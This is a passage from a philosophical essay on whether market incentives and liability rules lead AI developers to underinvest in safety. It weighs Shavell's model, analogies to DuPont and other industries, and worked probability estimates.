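The externality argument can be used in the same way against the claim that markets will keep AI safe, for instance because a catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it. The prospect of ruin is not enough to make a company sufficiently careful. In the example based on Shavell's model, a catastrophe costing $5 trillion would ruin both a company with assets of $5 trillion and one with $800 billion. The richer company spends the best amount on care, but the poorer one spends little more than half as much.

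This criticism doesn't rely on comparing AI with other industries. Nor does Shavell's model have to be accurate, as long as it is one reasonable description of an AI company. The criticism also avoids the difficulty of testing claims that hold only when other things are equal. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that such claims are powerful as criticism even if other things are never equal in reality. To rebut the criticism, a defender of markets would have to show that developers take enough care in every reasonable model, perhaps because one of the argument's premises is plainly false of AI developers.

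However, the same test applies to the claim that AI developers will underinvest in safety. The claim follows in Shavell's basic model, but not in models where the firm's victims are well-informed customers, or where an insurer covers all the harm and can see how careful the firm is. Theory predicts underinvestment only if we can rule those models out. For AI we probably can, since most victims would be strangers to the developer and insurers would cover little of the harm, but we have to learn this from facts about AI and insurance rather than from the proof. We also have to decide which models are reasonable, which Gilboa and colleagues leave to common sense. That judgment may still depend on similarity, since it is hard to call a model reasonable without thinking that it resembles its subject.

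Schelling wrote that very simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that". But Sugden argues that we would underrate Schelling and Akerlof if we treated their models only as counterexamples, because both writers spend so long discussing real cases. Supporters of the externality argument usually want more than a counterexample too. Weil wants courts to change the law of damages, and Barnes wants donations. But a person can accept that markets might fail to keep AI safe and still think that a new liability rule would do more harm than good.

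The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Is the argument an analogy? | Does it need past markets? | What would weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins | Hardly | No | Evidence that executives are unlike other people |
| Mill | No | Not for the tendency, but predictions need some observations | Strong opposing causes, or causes that don't add up |
| Hausman | No | They help, but other evidence could replace them | Careful firms whose care nobody can explain |
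| Sugden | Yes, with an invented firm | Only to make that firm credible | A relevant difference between that firm and AI companies |
| Hoyningen-Huene | No, the model only suggests an explanation | No, but it needs evidence against rival explanations | A rival explanation that fits as well |
| Gilboa and colleagues, models as cases | Yes, entirely | No, but they count equally | Similar cases that point the other way |
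| Gilboa and colleagues, theory as criticism | No, if the model is reasonable | No | Proof that developers are careful in every reasonable model |

We can use different accounts for different purposes. In a debate with someone who trusts the market to keep AI safe, it is enough to use the model as a criticism of that view, and this use is the hardest to attack because it claims so little. A legislator deciding how heavily to tax AI developers needs a prediction, including some idea of how much they underinvest in safety. Hausman's account seems the most useful for that, since it lets evidence from many sources support a general claim without requiring AI to resemble any one of them. But Sugden is right that the claim goes beyond what anyone has proved, and the legislator will have to judge whether real developers are enough like the firm in the proof.

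## What remains if every precedent is rejected

A critic might say that DuPont, the Texas drillers and the New England bankers are irrelevant because AI developers resemble no earlier industry. Whether this objection defeats the externality argument depends on how its supporters use these precedents.

One person might argue by analogy that OpenAI will neglect the rest of us, because DuPont neglected its neighbours and OpenAI resembles DuPont. Another might use DuPont, the drillers and the bankers as evidence for the general premise that firms give too little weight to harm they don't pay for. From that premise, it follows that OpenAI will give too little weight to the harm from a catastrophe, because it is a firm and wouldn't pay for most of that harm.

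Aristotle described both ways of reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In his argument from example, an Athenian recalls that Thebes suffered from fighting its neighbours, the Phocians. He concludes that it is bad to fight neighbours, and therefore that Athens shouldn't fight its neighbour Thebes. The argument from likeness goes from one case to a similar one without stating a generalisation. Aristotle recommended it for debates, because an opponent is less likely to notice the generalisation and dispute it.

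Once we accept that it is bad to fight neighbours, we no longer need the example of the Phocians. Thebes is a neighbour, so it is bad to fight Thebes. In the same way, anyone who already believes that firms discount harm they don't pay for can apply this to OpenAI without citing a chemical company as a precedent.

### Reasoning from DuPont to OpenAI

Whether DuPont is a precedent for OpenAI depends on how similar the two companies are, but there is no correct way to count the properties they share. Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in another. To apply this rule, someone has to decide which properties to count, and people choose the ones that suit them. A campaigner could point out that both companies have investors and laboratories, and OpenAI's lawyers could answer that only DuPont makes chemicals.

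Judges have to decide which similarities matter. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who became ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The customer could not have examined the drink beforehand. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although a lift has little in common with ginger beer. But another court refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about the faults.

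In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher Norton denies that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that an analogy is good when a particular fact holds in both cases and supports the conclusion. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops catching the sun, as on earth. This inference rests on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows the same way in both places. It doesn't depend on the earth in particular. Norton says Galileo could equally have described someone turning their head in a lantern-lit room, so that the light catches the tip of the nose first.

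For DuPont and OpenAI, the shared fact might be that both companies choose precautions by comparing their own costs with their own benefits. If that is true of OpenAI, and it wouldn't have to pay for most of a catastrophe, we have a reason to expect it to take too little care, and we can drop DuPont from the argument, as we could the lantern. If it is false, no list of similarities between the two companies will support that conclusion. On Norton's account, then, the direct comparison either relies on a general premise or doesn't support the conclusion.

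Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, objects that people often reason well by analogy before they know any such fact. A student who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter may guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The guess is sensible even if the student has no general theorem in mind. Bartha holds that a generalisation can be the goal of an analogy instead of a step in it, and that we test the analogy by looking for obstacles to that generalisation.

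His test starts with the critical factors, the features that played an essential part in the original case. At least one of them must be known to have a counterpart in the new case, and none must be known to lack one. A critical factor missing from the new case is a critical disanalogy and defeats the argument, while other differences don't matter.

The 1984 decision to carry on polluting had several possible critical factors:

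- The incinerator would have cost DuPont money.
- Most of the harm fell on the neighbours.
- DuPont could expect to pay late and lightly.
- The neighbours didn't know about the pollution.

The first two have counterparts at AI companies. The third does too, though for a different reason, since a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe even if a court acted at once. It's doubtful that the fourth does, because newspapers regularly discuss the dangers of AI. If DuPont would have bought the incinerator had its neighbours known, this difference could seriously weaken the analogy.

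The Texas drillers suggest that neglect doesn't always require secrecy, since the state knew about the wells they abandoned. But by citing the drillers, we have started to build a general premise from several industries and are no longer relying on a resemblance between OpenAI and DuPont.

Even an analogy that passes Bartha's test shows only that its conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts that such tests may help scientists look for good analogies, but insists that an analogy without a true shared fact is a fallacy. Bartha and Norton disagree, for example, about nineteenth-century physicists who expected the light from hydrogen to follow the same pattern as the notes of a tuning fork or a violin string. Bartha thinks the expectation was reasonable at the time, but Norton calls it a fallacy because hydrogen's light doesn't follow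 that pattern. On either account, a resemblance to DuPont could not by itself make it probable that OpenAI underinvests in safety.

### Reasoning through a general premise

A general premise also needs limits. Marie Curie inferred from only a few samples of radium chloride that its crystals always have the same form as those of barium chloride. Norton first described her conclusion as covering all samples. After criticism from Pat Corvini, he restricted it to samples prepared "under comparable conditions", because a different temperature or an impurity might change the crystals.

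Curie could generalise from so little because mineralogists had already learned which properties of crystals stay the same from one sample to the next. Location is not such a property, so she could not have inferred that all radium chloride is in Paris, even if all her samples were there.

The premise about firms needs similar limits. It might apply to companies whose managers care more about their own gains and losses than about strangers', provided no regulator or insurer makes them take enough care. The firms economists have studied differ in size, product and century, which is some evidence that those details don't matter. So the legislator's colleague has to identify a condition that AI developers don't meet. Pointing out that they are new isn't enough, because the samples of radium chloride Curie had yet to make were new too.

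A comparison can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. In the 1930s, physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Norton reports that this comparison gave good predictions of which nuclei would be stable against splitting but very poor predictions of the spacing of their energy levels. The behavior of past firms could likewise be good evidence that AI developers will underinvest in safety but poor evidence of how much.

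The colleague's objection defeats the direct comparison, which depends on OpenAI resembling DuPont, but it defeats the argument from a general premise only if that premise does not apply to AI developers.

### How much support the record adds

We can use invented numbers to see what the argument loses without the record of past firms. Suppose that before reading about any industry, the legislator gives a 0.7 probability to the premise that firms discount harm they don't pay for. She bases this on everyday experience and on experiments like Plott's. She then judges that the record of past firms is five times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 7:3 to 35:3, a probability of 35/38, or about 0.92.

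The argument's other premises are about AI, for example that a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns, and that regulators don't force it to take enough care. Suppose she gives these a 0.8 chance of all being true, whatever she believes about firms in general. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then

with the record: 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74

without the record: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

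If her colleague persuades her that past firms are no evidence about AI developers, the argument loses about a quarter of its support. The probability of underinvestment may be somewhat higher than either figure, since developers could also neglect safety for other reasons, such as ignorance of the danger.

The record matters more to people who start out with a better opinion of firms.

| Belief in the premise before the record | Support with the record | Support without it |
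|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

So two people can disagree about whether the argument depends on precedent without either being mistaken, because they expect different things of firms. Rejecting every precedent barely weakens the argument for someone who finds it obvious that firms discount harm to strangers, but someone who expects firms to be decent needs past examples, such as polluters, to be persuaded.

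If the legislator thinks there is an even chance that the record applies to AI developers, her belief in the premise is halfway between 0.7 and 0.92, and the argument's support is 0.65.

Her figures could be wrong. Economists tend to study industries where something went wrong, so five to one may be too high. At two to one, the support with the record would be 0.66. She may also have counted the record twice if her initial 0.7 already reflected newspaper stories about polluters.

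The premises about AI deserve at least as much attention. If she gave them a 0.5 chance of all being true instead of 0.8, the support would fall from 0.74 to 0.46, a larger drop than from rejecting the whole record. Even 0.8 may be too high. The list for Shavell's model had seven unproven premises besides the one about how companies behave. If they were independent, each would need a probability of about 0.97 for all seven to have a 0.8 chance of being true.

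Showing that AI developers are unlike earlier firms can only bring the legislator's estimate back down to 0.56. To lower it further, she needs a reason to think that AI developers are more careful than she first supposed, or that one of the premises about AI is false.

### Which differences deny a premise

People who reject the precedents usually have in mind specific ways that AI differs from past markets. Five of these differences come up often, and they affect the theory in very different ways.

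Tsoy argues that businesses may pay more for a safer AI model, which is consistent with the externality theory because the theory already assumes that a company spends on safety whenever doing so earns or saves it money. This demand may distinguish AI from some polluting industries, although DuPont's customers presumably also wanted their frying pans to be safe. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus.

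Even if AI differs from past markets because its customers pay for safety, that would undermine a premise of the externality argument only if the precautions they pay for were also enough to prevent a catastrophe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) accepts that markets reward companies for safety that customers value and can observe, but treats harm to everyone else as an externality. Companies may also care more about looking safe than about being safe. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that they may prefer to develop safety tests themselves so that they can shape them to their advantage. Paying outsiders to develop the tests would only partly solve this, because the outsiders may win more business if their tests are easy.

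**Some victims are customers.** For ordinary accidents, this difference does contradict a premise of the externality argument. In Shavell's model, customers who understand the risk pay less for a riskier product, which gives even a judgment-proof firm a reason to take care.

However, that works because customers can avoid the danger by not buying. Someone who refuses to buy a dangerous ladder can't fall off it, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is no safer from a pandemic that another user creates. Customers have no selfish reason to demand a discount for that risk, however well they understand it, so in a catastrophe they are in much the same position as strangers. A few customers may be important enough for a developer to change its plans to keep them, but they would have to care about more than the product they were buying.

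Some developers have charters or founders committed to safety, which bears directly on the argument's premise about how companies behave. If a company's leaders give strangers' losses their full weight, and can act on it, the argument fails for that company even if every past polluter was selfish.

Suppose the legislator thinks there is an even chance that this is true of one developer. For that company, the argument's support falls from 0.74 to 0.37, below the 0.56 that remains if every precedent is rejected. So a supporter of the argument can't dismiss founders' commitments just because the theory is general.

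But a sincere commitment can still be too weak. Leaders who count half of the harm to others still spend too little, as the example of the invented company with a partial conscience showed. A charter may allow a company to spend more on protecting strangers without requiring it to. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that such measures work in the long term. It also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, so good intentions could become harder to act on as competition increases.

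One company's commitment to safety doesn't protect us from the others. If four out of five developers took enough care, the externality argument would still apply to the fifth, which might cause a catastrophe on its own.

DuPont's neighbours eventually sued, but nobody could sue an AI developer after everyone had died. A commenter suggested to Weil that courts could divide liability among the AI company, its programmers and whoever operated the system. Weil replied that this does little good if "no one is alive to sue or be sued", or if the legal system has stopped working.

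This difference between AI and past industries is real, but it strengthens the theory, which assumes that courts can't make the developer pay for most of a catastrophe. The developers would still lose their company and their lives, which gives them some reason to be careful, but probably not enough, as we saw in the section on shared death.

The same difference does weaken another argument from precedent, that liability and insurance would make AI developers safer because compulsory insurance made the Texas drillers safer. The analogy fails for an extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Weil's proposed charges for near misses avoid this problem only if near misses happen. If they don't, he isn't sure that any politically realistic policy would help much. So a person could accept the drillers as evidence that firms discount harm they don't pay for, but reject them as evidence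 for a remedy.

**Governments may back the firms.** If a government promised to rescue a developer after a disaster, the developer would have less to lose and would take less care. In the example based on Shavell's model, a promise to save half of the company's assets would cut its spending on care from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion and double the risk of a catastrophe. Such backing would worsen the underinvestment the theory predicts. It also wouldn't be new, since governments have often rescued banks.

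A government could instead promise to compensate the victims. That would help them, but it wouldn't change what the company stands to lose, so the company would have no new reason to be careful.

Government backing that came with close supervision might make a premise false, because inspectors could force the company to take enough care. Whether they would depends on the government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that could slow their own AI industry, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting similar ones. A government that wanted to win a race might supervise its developers closely and still push them to hurry.

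Of the five differences, the founders' commitments threaten the argument most, and supervision by a cautious government could do the same. An objector who relies on either one has to show what developers or governments actually do, whether or not chemical companies were similar.

### If nothing from the past counts

The legislator's colleague also replies that the legislator's 0.7 came from everyday experience and laboratory experiments, which are evidence from the past too. Economists learned that "firms respond to incentives" by watching firms. If AI is truly unlike anything before it, she says, we have to give up that generalisation as well.

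She is right that we learned from observation that companies respond to incentives. Logic alone could not have established this, and without it we could conclude nothing about OpenAI from Shavell's proof.

Rejecting every precedent would also remove every reason to expect developers to be careful. We might expect care because executives want to live, customers leave companies they don't trust, or founders often keep their promises, but we learned all of these things from the past too. Even the pauses of 2026 would be no evidence about 2027, because by then they will be precedents themselves and the models will be different.

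Neither the colleague nor a supporter of the argument could therefore say whether developers are likely to spend enough on safety. The supporter could only point out that nobody has grounds for reassurance. That may justify watching the companies closely, but it is a much weaker claim than the externality argument.

She could instead accept what we know about people and reject only what we know about earlier industries. That is coherent, but it doesn't change the legislator's 0.7 or the 0.56 that depends on it. She can't, however, keep the evidence that people fear death and value their reputation while discarding the evidence that they discount harm to strangers, unless she can explain why only the evidence about strangers fails to apply to AI developers.

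Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that each inference from what we have observed to what we haven't depends on particular facts, not on a universal rule, and that we can control the risk of being wrong by investigating those facts. On this view, we could ask whether the people who set an AI company's safety budget ever approve a precaution that costs the company more than it could gain, and how large the benefit to strangers has to be before they do. We wouldn't have to decide whether the past as a whole is a guide to AI.
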